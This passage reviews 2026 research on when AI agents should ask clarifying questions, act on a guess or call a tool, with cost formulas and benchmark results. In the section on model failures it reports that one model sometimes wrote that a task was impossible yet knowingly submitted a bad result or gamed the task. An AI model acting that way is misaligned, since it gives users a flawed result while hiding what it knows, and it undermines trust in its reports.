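*r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *L*

Suppose the airline lets customers reverse a change within an hour, at a cost of €6 in effort. With *L* = €100 and a 90% chance that the customer notices the mistake in time, a wrong guess costs 0.9 × €6 + 0.1 × €100 = €15.40 on average. The agent guesses wrong 20% of the time, so its expected loss from acting is about €3. That is less than the €5 cost of asking, so it should act. If the chance of noticing is only 50%, the expected loss rises to €10.60 and the agent should ask. The option to reverse a change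 therefore justifies guessing here only if the customer is likely to notice the mistake in time.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that makes this comparison. A language model lists what the user might mean, simulates how they would answer a question or correct an action, and estimates how good the result would be in each case. The agent asks only if asking has the higher expected value after costs. In the test with ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B, letting the user correct answers lowered the total number of agent questions and user corrections for REVOIR but raised it for every other method.

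REVOIR also did well when corrections weren't possible. In simulated cooking tasks where each user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked about five times as many as REVOIR but satisfied 44% of the preferences. An agent that always asked scored about 6 points lower than REVOIR.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. The users were also simulated, which matters especially for corrections, because a simulated user can compare every answer with the intention in its script, while a real airline customer may not notice the wrong flight until the day of travel.

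### Asking early or late

So far, the agent has faced a single decision, but a coding or office agent may take dozens of actions before it finds that it is missing information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how the value of an answer to a clarifying question changes as the work goes on.

The experiment used 84 tasks with missing information from the LHAW set described earlier. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks with real tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). The missing information could be the goal, an input such as a file's location, a constraint, or background context. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 added on MCP-Atlas.

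To separate the value of an answer from the agent's skill at asking for it, the researchers switched off the ask tool and inserted the missing fact themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the task, based on how many actions the same model needed when it had the full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent either had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing fact. With three attempts in each condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

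Gulati and colleagues expected the value of an answer to follow

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

where VOI(0) is the value of having the fact at the start and *C*(*t*), the agent's commitment, is the share of its actions so far that depend on the fact. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, VOI(0) is 0.40. Once *C* reaches 0.75, the answer can add at most 0.10.

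The bound is best read as an intuition. It assumes that the agent can't undo any action that depended on the missing fact, but a coding agent can usually rewrite a file. If the agent's first action depended on that fact, *C* would already be 1 and the bound would imply that an answer is worthless, which is clearly too pessimistic.

The table gives pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts).

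| Missing fact | Known from start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

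On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet, but without clarification the models produced JSON, a format for programs, instead of CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

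Answers about missing inputs lost their value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records may find out without the user by listing the tables and looking. Gulati and colleagues conclude that input answers keep some value until about halfway through the task, but the evidence is thin. When the answer came at 30% or 50%, pass@3 was only 0.03 higher than with no answer, a difference of about one of the 28 combinations of task and model.

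On SWE-Bench Pro, answers supplied 70% or 90% of the way through a task beat no answer for all four kinds of information. For example, a constraint supplied at 90% gave a pass@3 of 0.68, against 0.56 without it. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Even on MCP-Atlas, the goal scores of 0.39 and 0.40 are practically equal. An agent that discovers a gap late should therefore still consider asking, especially if it can still revise its work.

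### When models asked by themselves

In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the models an ask tool and ran each 100 times on office tasks that lacked information.

| Model | Runs with a question | Average point of first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

The models chose when to ask, but the prompt encouraged asking. It warned them that critical information might be missing and told them to use the tool for any missing details. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, but every task lacked some information, so this isn't over-asking in the usual sense, although Gulati and colleagues call the model an "over-clarifier". Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% of runs against 3%), perhaps because it asked better questions or because it was better at the tasks.

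Gulati and colleagues also conclude that no model asked at the best time. Their best time for asking about goals comes from curves that combine all three benchmarks. On the office tasks alone, agents given the goal at 10% had a pass@3 of 0.11, compared with 0.12 for agents never given it. These tasks were so hard that even fully informed agents usually failed, so we can't tell from them how much the models lost by asking late.

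Asking at the first sign of doubt isn't always best either, because a lookup may provide the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents working on several tasks that share one person's attention. Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed, which strengthens the case for asking, and an agent can often do other work while it waits for a reply. But searching leaves the person free to help with other tasks, so whether a question is worth asking depends partly on who else needs that person.

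### Can an agent trust its own probabilities?

The rule needs a value for *p*, and a language model's estimate may be wrong. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the guesses it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. Suppose the airline agent estimates 97% when its true chance is 80%. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 95%, so it books without asking and has an expected loss of €20, when a question would have cost €5. With *L* = 10, the threshold is 50%, so the agent would book without asking at either estimate. Overconfidence does the most harm when mistakes are expensive, because the threshold is then close to 100% and a small error can push the estimate above it.

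Dong and colleagues found that two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were reasonably calibrated when they guessed animals in a game of 20 questions. The models were less well calibrated when they diagnosed diseases, where the researchers made a correct answer worth ten times as much.

Their agent still matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and cost, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each combination. The table shows its results with Gemini on the combined guessing and diagnosis task. The score is the reward for correct answers minus the cost of the questions.

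| Cost setting | Best tuned alternative | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost per question, the best alternative to the rule was to ask nothing. The agent following the rule kept asking and ended with a negative score, which suggests that the rule overestimated the value of the answers. With accurate probabilities, an agent wouldn't on average lose more by asking than it gained from the answers.

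Developers can estimate *p* from records, such as how often customers reversed the agent's bookings, instead of asking the model how sure it is. For expensive actions, they can require a question every time, as the τ-bench policy does. If an agent performs only one kind of action, a tuned confidence threshold may be enough. In Dong and colleagues' tests, the right threshold sometimes did as well as the full calculation, but it had to be retuned for each task and cost.

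### What does a question cost the user?

The other unknown is *c*, since nobody has yet established what a typical question costs in money or in task performance. Dong and colleagues assume that each question costs the same, which they call a first approximation because measuring mental effort is an open research problem. But the cost surely varies. A tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and any question is worse during a meeting.

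Two recent studies measured parts of the cost of asking, *c*. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations and judged which was more tiring. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the paper's cost formula matched the annotators' judgment in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. Question length predicted their judgment hardly better than chance (57%), while how worthwhile the questions were predicted it almost as well as the full formula (74%). A pointless question is therefore more tiring than a useful one of the same length, so *c* isn't independent of the value of the answer. But the study only ranks conversations and doesn't give a cost in euros that an agent could compare with €20.

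Questions can also save the user time later. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing the model's response, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who hadn't. This saving of about 26 seconds could be more than the time needed to answer a short question. But people who had answered questions were just as quick when the response contained an error, so they may check less carefully after being consulted, which would raise *L*.

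Developers often don't need an exact value of *c*. In the flight example with *L* = 100, the agent should ask if a question costs less than €20, and with *L* = 10 it should act if a question costs more than €2. A developer who thinks the cost is between €3 and €15 would therefore have the agent ask in the first case and act in the second, without needing a more precise estimate.

Developers can also use experiments to estimate how much each extra question improves results. Removing the busy executive's note from Pu and colleagues' prompt gained Claude Sonnet 4.5 the equivalent of about 32 points on a single task for each extra question (an average of 6.6 points per trial, times 300 trials, divided by 62 extra questions). Adding the supervisor's note gained only about 9 points per extra question. A developer who would accept an interruption only for a gain of at least 20 points on a task should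 therefore remove the executive's note but not add the supervisor's.

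## Do agents ask too rarely or too often?

An agent under-asks when it guesses instead of asking a question worth asking, and over-asks when it asks a question that wasn't. In most tests from 2026, agents under-asked, and many of the questions they did ask missed the facts that mattered. There is less evidence on over-asking because few of these tests include requests that are already complete.

### Hidden gaps in coding and database tasks

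Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, tested agents on 300 tasks that lack necessary information. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. In half of the tasks the agent changes the code of a real software project. In the other half it answers a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Annotators gave each task three to five gaps, which the paper calls blockers:

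- **Missing information (42%).** A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor race, but nothing defines "quick".
- **Ambiguous requests (36%).** A question covers "countries in the Middle East", and people disagree about which countries those are.
- **Contradictions (22%).** A question asks about schools in northern California but names schools in southern California.

A gap qualified only if it had one correct answer that the agent could neither guess nor look up. The number of times a program should retry a failed request is a poor choice, because programmers commonly choose three and an agent could guess that. The researchers then used trial runs to check that the gaps mattered. Reference models without an ask tool had to pass a task no more than 5% of the time, and at least one model had to pass close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

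During the test, the agent can ask questions through a tool called `ask_human`. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one, and a very broad question gets none. The tool is therefore stricter than a helpful colleague would be.

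### Ask-F1

To score the questions, Elfeki and colleagues combine two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps, and the agent asks five questions, three of which resolve a different gap each. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. Ask-F1 is low if either measure is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. An agent that needed 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps would have a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, giving an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

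Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight and every irrelevant question the same penalty, so it can't show whether a particular question was worth interrupting the user for. And because every task has at least three gaps, the benchmark never tests whether an agent avoids asking questions when a request is complete.

### The drop in pass rates

The table gives pass@3, first with all the facts in the prompt and then with only the ask tool. Elfeki and colleagues published these results in April 2026.

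| Model | Tasks | All facts given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
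| GPT-5.4 Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |

The models could do most of the work when they had the facts, but they didn't learn enough of them by asking. On software tasks, every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that general engineering knowledge makes the problem worse there, because a model that knows the usual way to do something may not notice that a project needs a different one.

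A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always come with a higher pass rate. On software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 (28%) but the highest pass rate, and nearly three in four of its questions were irrelevant. Developers might still choose it if they care only about finished tasks and their users don't mind interruptions.

Pass rates fall so far because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If it resolves each gap with probability *r*, independently of the others, its chance of resolving all *k* gaps in one attempt is *r*ᵏ. With a recall of 60% and four gaps, that is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one complete success is

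1 − (1 − 0.13)³ ≈ 0.34

Gemini resolved 60% of the gaps in the SQL tasks and passed 34% of the tasks. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude, which matches its actual score. Matches this close are partly luck, because the formula ignores the mistakes that agents make even when they have all the information they need. The formula is far off for GPT-5.4 Pro, predicting less than 1% when the model passed 17%. That model probably resolved all the gaps in a few tasks and hardly any in the rest.

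In ordinary use, an agent gets only one attempt at a request. By the same calculation, it would have to find each gap about 97% of the time to resolve all four 90% of the time. But the benchmark gives an agent that resolves three of the four gaps the same zero as one that resolves none, whereas a real user might gladly accept the first result and correct the last detail.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

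An agent told to ask all its questions before it starts may miss many that it would notice while working. Elfeki and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL requests and the ask tool, but no access to the databases or their documentation. Recall fell from 63% to 11%.

The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. The other kinds usually appear only when the agent looks at the data. For example, a request for the schools with the best "overall" rating seems clear until the agent finds seven similar rating columns.

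This makes it harder to time questions well, because answers about a task's goal lose most of their value early in the task, but an agent that hasn't explored yet doesn't know what to ask. A reasonable compromise is to explore briefly and then ask questions, as in plan mode.

### How each model family failed

Elfeki and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, sort more than 3,600 failures by type. The three families failed in different ways.

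**OpenAI's models** usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they lacked information, so they had no reason to ask. When asked about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 Pro dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. On the SQL tasks, wrong beliefs accounted for about 80% of the reasoning failures of both OpenAI models, whether or not they had the ask tool.

**Claude Opus 4.6** was better at noticing that something was wrong, but often did nothing about it. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models because it explored at length, and it sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. On SQL, it knowingly submitted a bad result in 9 of the 20 failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or gamed the task, and in 8 of 20 when it had the ask tool. The option to ask therefore made little difference, though these are small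 numbers.

**Gemini 3.1 Pro** responded most to the tool, at least on SQL. Without the tool, 56% of the model's tool-use failures came from never making the critical call, such as running the query. With it, that share fell to 18%, but most of the remaining failures were calls with wrong details. The tool brought no such improvement on software tasks.

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, so these habits can change, but they need different remedies. A reminder to ask when unsure might help Claude, which often detected that it was stuck, though it would help less with a model that was confident in a wrong answer.

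### Gaps made by deletion

Another Scale AI team came to a different view of OpenAI's models. Pu and colleagues, whose notes about "supervisors" and "busy executives" changed how often an agent asked, created their incomplete tasks automatically in February 2026:

1. A language model splits a complete request into separate pieces of information. It scores each piece from 0 to 1 for criticality (would a wrong value ruin the task?) and for guessability (could the agent work it out?). The priority of a piece is criticality × (1 − guessability).
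2. The model deletes one or two pieces and adjusts the wording around them.
3. Agents attempt the shortened request several times, and the researchers classify it by the results.

The final set has 285 variants. Pu and colleagues call 121 of them outcome-critical because every trial failed. Another 94 are divergent, because some trials succeeded and results differed from one trial to the next. The other 70 are benign, because the agents succeeded every time and so must have inferred the missing information. The researchers discarded variants that had become new, complete tasks, such as "find all users aged 18 to 34" shortened to "find all users", because they left the agent nothing to ask about.

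Testing the gaps in this way is better than having someone judge whether a request looks ambiguous, because a gap that looks serious may be easy to fill. But the deletions can be clumsy, and the odd wording they leave might alert an agent that something is missing. For example, the pipeline removed "horizontally centered" from a spreadsheet request, leaving "Make sure all cell values are in their cells".

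Real users probably describe details vaguely more often than they leave them out. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 19%, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. They suggest that agents guess confidently when a phrase is vague, but may ask when a detail is obviously missing. The 285 published variants only delete details, so they may overstate how well agents notice gaps in real requests.

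### Who asked, and what they gained

The table shows the share of trials in which each model asked at least one question when it had an ask tool.

| Model | MCP-Atlas (short tool tasks) | TheAgentCompany (office work) | SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
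| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks for clarification too often and the Gemini models too rarely. They base this partly on the improvement in pass@3 per question asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question, while the other models gained 0.15 to 0.17.

Gain per question can mislead, because a model can score high by asking only the single most useful question and skipping others that were worth asking. As an average, it also doesn't show whether one more question would have helped enough to justify asking it. With the ask tool, GPT-5.2's pass@3 on MCP-Atlas rose from 42% to 74%, and no other model gained more. On SWE-Bench Pro it rose by 22 points to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing and Gemini 3 Flash lost a point.

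The benign variants, where agents could manage without an answer, give better evidence of over-asking. In a separate experiment on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of outcome-critical trials and 58% of benign ones, so it didn't distinguish well between them. When a prompt made it write a plan first, it asked in 77% of outcome-critical trials and 88% of benign ones. Planning may raise doubts that the agent doesn't need to settle, but the benign figures come from only 15 variants.

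### Faults in the questions

Pu and colleagues also had a language model check the questions for faults. The table gives the share of trials with each fault, out of the trials in which the agent asked something.

| Model | Poorly formed | Wrong target | Too many or needless | Too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 47% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77% | 46% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 39% | 15% | 25% |
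| Gemini 3 Pro | 52% | 36% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 35% | 8% | 31% |

By far the most common fault was the compound question, such as "Which file should I use, what format do you want, and who is it for?" The user may answer one part and overlook the others, but independent questions can often share a message without harm. When the simulated user on MCP-Atlas knew only one of the answers, it gave that one and said it wasn't sure about the rest. The 97% figure therefore makes GPT-5.2's questions look worse than they were. Compound questions would do more harm in HiL-Bench, because `ask_human` resolves at most one gap per question.

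Asking about the wrong thing is a more serious fault, since it interrupts the user without getting the missing information. Averaged over the five models, 41% of trials with questions had this fault, rising to 58% when only failed trials are counted. Some of that increase may reflect harder tasks, where agents are more likely both to overlook the important missing information and to fail for other reasons.

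### Why OpenAI's models look like both

One Scale AI team judged that OpenAI's models asked too many questions and the other judged that they asked too few, even though the models asked almost exactly the same number in both cases.

| | Pu and colleagues, MCP-Atlas | Elfeki and colleagues, SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Gaps per task | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Questions per task | 1.7 | 1.7 |
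| Where the gap is | In the request | Often visible only in the database |
| Main measure | Gain per question | Precision and recall |

GPT-5.2 asked roughly one question for each deleted piece of information. This seems excessive only compared with models that asked less than one question per task, or because some of the pieces were easy to infer. GPT-5.4 Pro asked fewer than one question for every two deleted pieces, and most of its questions did not target the missing information.

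The prompts may also have contributed. Pu and colleagues' prompt warned agents that information might be missing. Elfeki and colleagues describe no such warning, as they wanted to know whether agents notice gaps by themselves. The models differ too, and OpenAI's guides show that its models' readiness to ask can change from one release to the next. Neither team tested the other's models, so nobody can say how much each difference matters. "Over-asker" and "under-asker" describe a model in a particular test, and developers shouldn't expect the label to carry over to other prompts and tasks.

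### Searching instead of asking

Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, measured the effect of such a warning directly. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 questions, mainly in Chinese, that require several steps of web searching and contain 463 ambiguities. One question refers to a city that ranks among the top three for beer festivals, which could be Munich if the ranking is worldwide or Harbin if it covers only China. If the agent asks a suitable question, a simulated user provides the clue that resolves the ambiguity.

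With a neutral prompt, the best of 11 models answered 43% of the questions correctly. A second prompt warned the agents about possible ambiguity and told them to ask when necessary. For the ten models with valid results under both prompts, average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. The score for spotting ambiguity, which also penalises asking at steps that were already clear, rose from 45% to 65%. Kimi K2.6 went from asking 0.54 clarifying questions per task to 1.14. Even with the warning, no model averaged more than 1.4 clarifying questions per task, although the tasks contained 2.2 ambiguities on average.

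When these agents asked questions, they usually asked about the right thing. Under the neutral prompt, 79% to 95% of each agent's questions were well aimed. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share but asked only 0.07 questions per task. Search agents therefore had more trouble deciding to ask than deciding what to ask, while the agents on HiL-Bench's SQL tasks had trouble with both.

Tao and colleagues also compared what nine models did at 146 ambiguous steps that all of them reached.

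| What the agent did | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

More searching didn't help, because web results don't show which ranking the user had in mind. An agent that has found both Munich and Harbin already knows enough to ask. The difference between the two kinds of guessing is small, though, and could arise because agents search more at harder steps. The advantage of asking is much larger and appeared with every model, but it depends on a simulated user who always has the decisive clue.

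Agents noticed ambiguity more easily when the request contained a false statement. In one question, the researchers replaced "Land of Windmills", a nickname for the Netherlands, with a nickname that no country has. A search for that nickname finds nothing, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. When a description fits two real things, the first result looks like an answer, so the agent has less reason to suspect a problem.

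### Facts that change the plan

An agent can also ask many sensible questions and still miss the facts that matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built the Ask2Decide benchmark to measure this. In its 43 planning tasks, an agent assigns resources such as vehicles, nurses and aircraft using records that are incomplete or out of date. An "operator" knows today's facts and answers questions about specific objects.

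In one task, the agent plans the morning's rides for two vehicles. The records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline seems equally important, but the same plan is best whether or not that deadline is real. The researchers call this kind of look-alike detail a twin.

A program calculates how much each hidden fact *h* matters:

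Δ(*h*) = minₓ max{loss of plan *x* without *h*, loss of plan *x* with *h*}

The loss of a plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. For each plan, the program takes its larger loss across the two cases, then picks the plan for which that loss is smallest. If Δ(*h*) is zero, a single plan is best in both cases and the agent gains nothing by asking. The same holds for the value-of-information formula, which weights the cases by probability instead of considering only the worst one.

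The table shows how often four recent models, tested in November 2026, asked about each type of fact before submitting their first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that change the plan | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 39% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 36% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 36% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 2% | 0% |

Counting the facts that the operator sometimes volunteered, the first three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. This small preference disappeared on 17 larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins.

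The comparison is a little harsh on the agents, because whether a fact matters can depend on its value, which the agent learns only by asking. Vehicle 2's actual return time of 10:40 didn't affect the plan, but a return time of 9:00 might well have, so asking about it could be reasonable. A perfect agent would therefore also ask about some twins. It should still do better than these models, because it could use its planning software to test which return times would change the plan.

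Because the models were missing facts, their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the researchers supplied every fact at the start. The operator's rules make this result worse than it would be in a real office. If the agent asks "Are there any other constraints?", the operator tells it nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early.

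Ask2Decide also includes one of the few direct checks on over-asking. On 24 of the tasks, the operator listed every hidden fact in the first message. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then asked fewer than 0.1 questions per task, compared with more than four when it had to find the facts itself. The GPT-4o agents on ClarifyBench did far worse, all averaging at least one question per complete request. But the DeepSeek result covers only one model on planning tasks, and may not apply to requests that depend on the user's taste.

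### People hold back more than simulated users

In most of these tests, a language model plays the person who answers the agent. Tang and colleagues compared one such simulated person with real people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions and wrote 321 replies to an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

People and the simulated operator differed most after the agent proposed a wrong plan. In 43% of their replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. Overall, though, people's replies contained slightly more of the hidden facts (1.36 per reply against 1.24), even though they were shorter (24 characters on average against 35).

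With people, 33% of the first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 48% with the simulated operator. After revisions, the figures were 8% and 6%. This fits the pattern in the replies, since a simulated operator that explains every mistake makes it easy to recover from a bad start. A test that scores only the final result can therefore hide poor questions.

Real customers may be less helpful than these participants, who had the facts written in front of them and could use a tool that pointed to the relevant one. A customer may have forgotten the answer or never known it. The simulated users in the Scale AI tests and in DiscoBench always have the missing fact and provide it when the agent asks the right question. Those tests are useful for comparing agents, but they probably overstate how much an agent would gain by asking a real person.

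### Making the agent ask

If agents ask too rarely, a developer could require them to ask a question. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-6 Astra in *PersonaCUABench*, a benchmark of 74 browser tasks, such as finding information or sending an offer to a freelancer. A language model rewrites each request in the words of different people, including experts, students and pensioners, who may leave out details or add wishes of their own. The same model then answers the agent's questions in character.

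Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the rewritten requests lowered average task completion from 69% to 44%. The agents asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and 24% of those were about something the user had left out. Some of the other questions may still have been useful, because some of the simulated users wanted to approve a draft before the agent sent it.

When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate barely changed on the rewritten requests (43.4% to 42.1%) but fell from 58% to 47% on complete requests that involved an action. The simulated user had answered the needless question with new constraints that weren't part of the task. A real customer who has asked for the 19:40 might also answer "Do you have any other preferences?" with one that makes the booking harder.

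Asking couldn't have solved most of the problems in this benchmark. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse on a rewritten request than on the original. In 60% of them, the agent tried and failed to meet a requirement the user had stated. Only 17% were due entirely to things the user never mentioned. That share was 23% for the simulated pensioners and 6% for the experts, so an agent for the general public may need to ask more often than one for specialists.

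### How people react to clarifying questions

A good question can please the user and still have a bad effect. *Is That Clear?* found that people review an answer faster after clarifying questions, and it also tested whether they notice the answer's mistakes. The 180 participants used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant received one correct response and two that broke a stated requirement.

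Users who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt it understood them better. But they wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more responses without changes, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey about trust would not have shown the effect.

Participants were most likely to overlook a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, they needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. A response could follow that preference and still miss the deadline. Participants may have seen that the response reflected their answer and assumed the rest of it was right too.

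The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of a more personal response, since participants who answered questions also received suggestions that fitted their answers. The researchers had also selected the questions for quality, and the paper cites earlier research on web search in which good clarifying questions improved people's results and poor ones hindered them.

The airline agent's customer might answer "evening", see an evening flight in the confirmation and not notice that it leaves on Tuesday. The agent should therefore repeat the date, route and price when it asks for the final "yes", as well as the preference it just asked about.

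## When should an agent call a tool, and when should it answer or decline?

An agent can fill many gaps in its information without asking the user. If a customer wants to know the price of an extra bag, an airline agent can look it up or give the price it remembers from training. A lookup usually makes the answer more reliable, but it costs money and takes time, and the result can be misleading. An agent over-calls when it uses a tool the task doesn't need, and under-calls when it answers from memory but should have looked the answer up. If neither its tools nor its memory can help, it should decline.

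### What a lookup is worth

Suppose the agent would answer correctly from memory with probability *a*. A lookup corrects a wrong answer with probability *g* and spoils a right one with probability *h*, so it changes the agent's accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*

If a wrong answer costs *L*, and the call costs *m* in fees and delay, the agent should call the tool when

[(1 − *a*) × *g* − *a* × *h*] × *L* > *m*

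The table uses illustrative numbers for a web search: *L* = €10, *m* = €0.05, *g* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.05.

| Customer's question | Right from memory | Change in accuracy | Value of the search, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is a codeshare flight?" | 99% | −4 points | −€0.42 |
| "Can I take a guitar into the cabin?" | 90% | +3.5 points | €0.35 |
| "How much is an extra bag to Rome?" | 60% | +29 points | €2.90 |

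The agent should search for the guitar rule and the bag price, but not for the meaning of "codeshare", even if the search were free. With these numbers, it should answer from memory only when it is more than about 94% sure. The search fee hardly affects that threshold. If search results never misled the agent, the threshold would rise above 99%, so looking something up in the airline's own price list is worthwhile far more often than searching the open web.

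Calling a tool can make an agent's answer worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports a case where a web search returned the wrong value for an identifier that the model had remembered correctly, and the system then used the wrong value in a calculation. In other cases, a search for an obscure fact found nothing, and the model gave an empty answer when it might have been right without the tool.

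### When tools help and when they hurt

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured these gains and losses directly by running each task once without a tool and once with a compulsory tool call. (Shi and colleagues' separate paper on over-calling has the same main title.) A model truly needs the tool if its score without it falls below an acceptable level. The tool's true utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, so a tool can't help a model that already scores perfectly.

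In one test, models described 500 people, places and other things mentioned in real chat logs, and a language model checked the facts. GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of the 500, and a web search moved 44% of those to a higher accuracy band. Of the 150 it could already describe well, the search moved 32% to a lower band. Most fell only to the middle band, which starts just below a score of 0.9, so some of the losses may be small.

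A tool can also reduce accuracy because the model uses it badly. Llama 3.2 3B solved 2% of a set of hard arithmetic problems when it called a calculator on 97% of them. When the researchers limited calculator calls to 20% of the problems, it solved 14% of the set.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that access to tools can also lower accuracy on school-level maths. The paper counted a question as simple for a model if the model answered it correctly in at least half of eight attempts without tools. With tools available, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on its simple questions fell from 98% to 86%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 95%. On the questions that were hard for Gemini, tools raised its accuracy from 12% to 63%.

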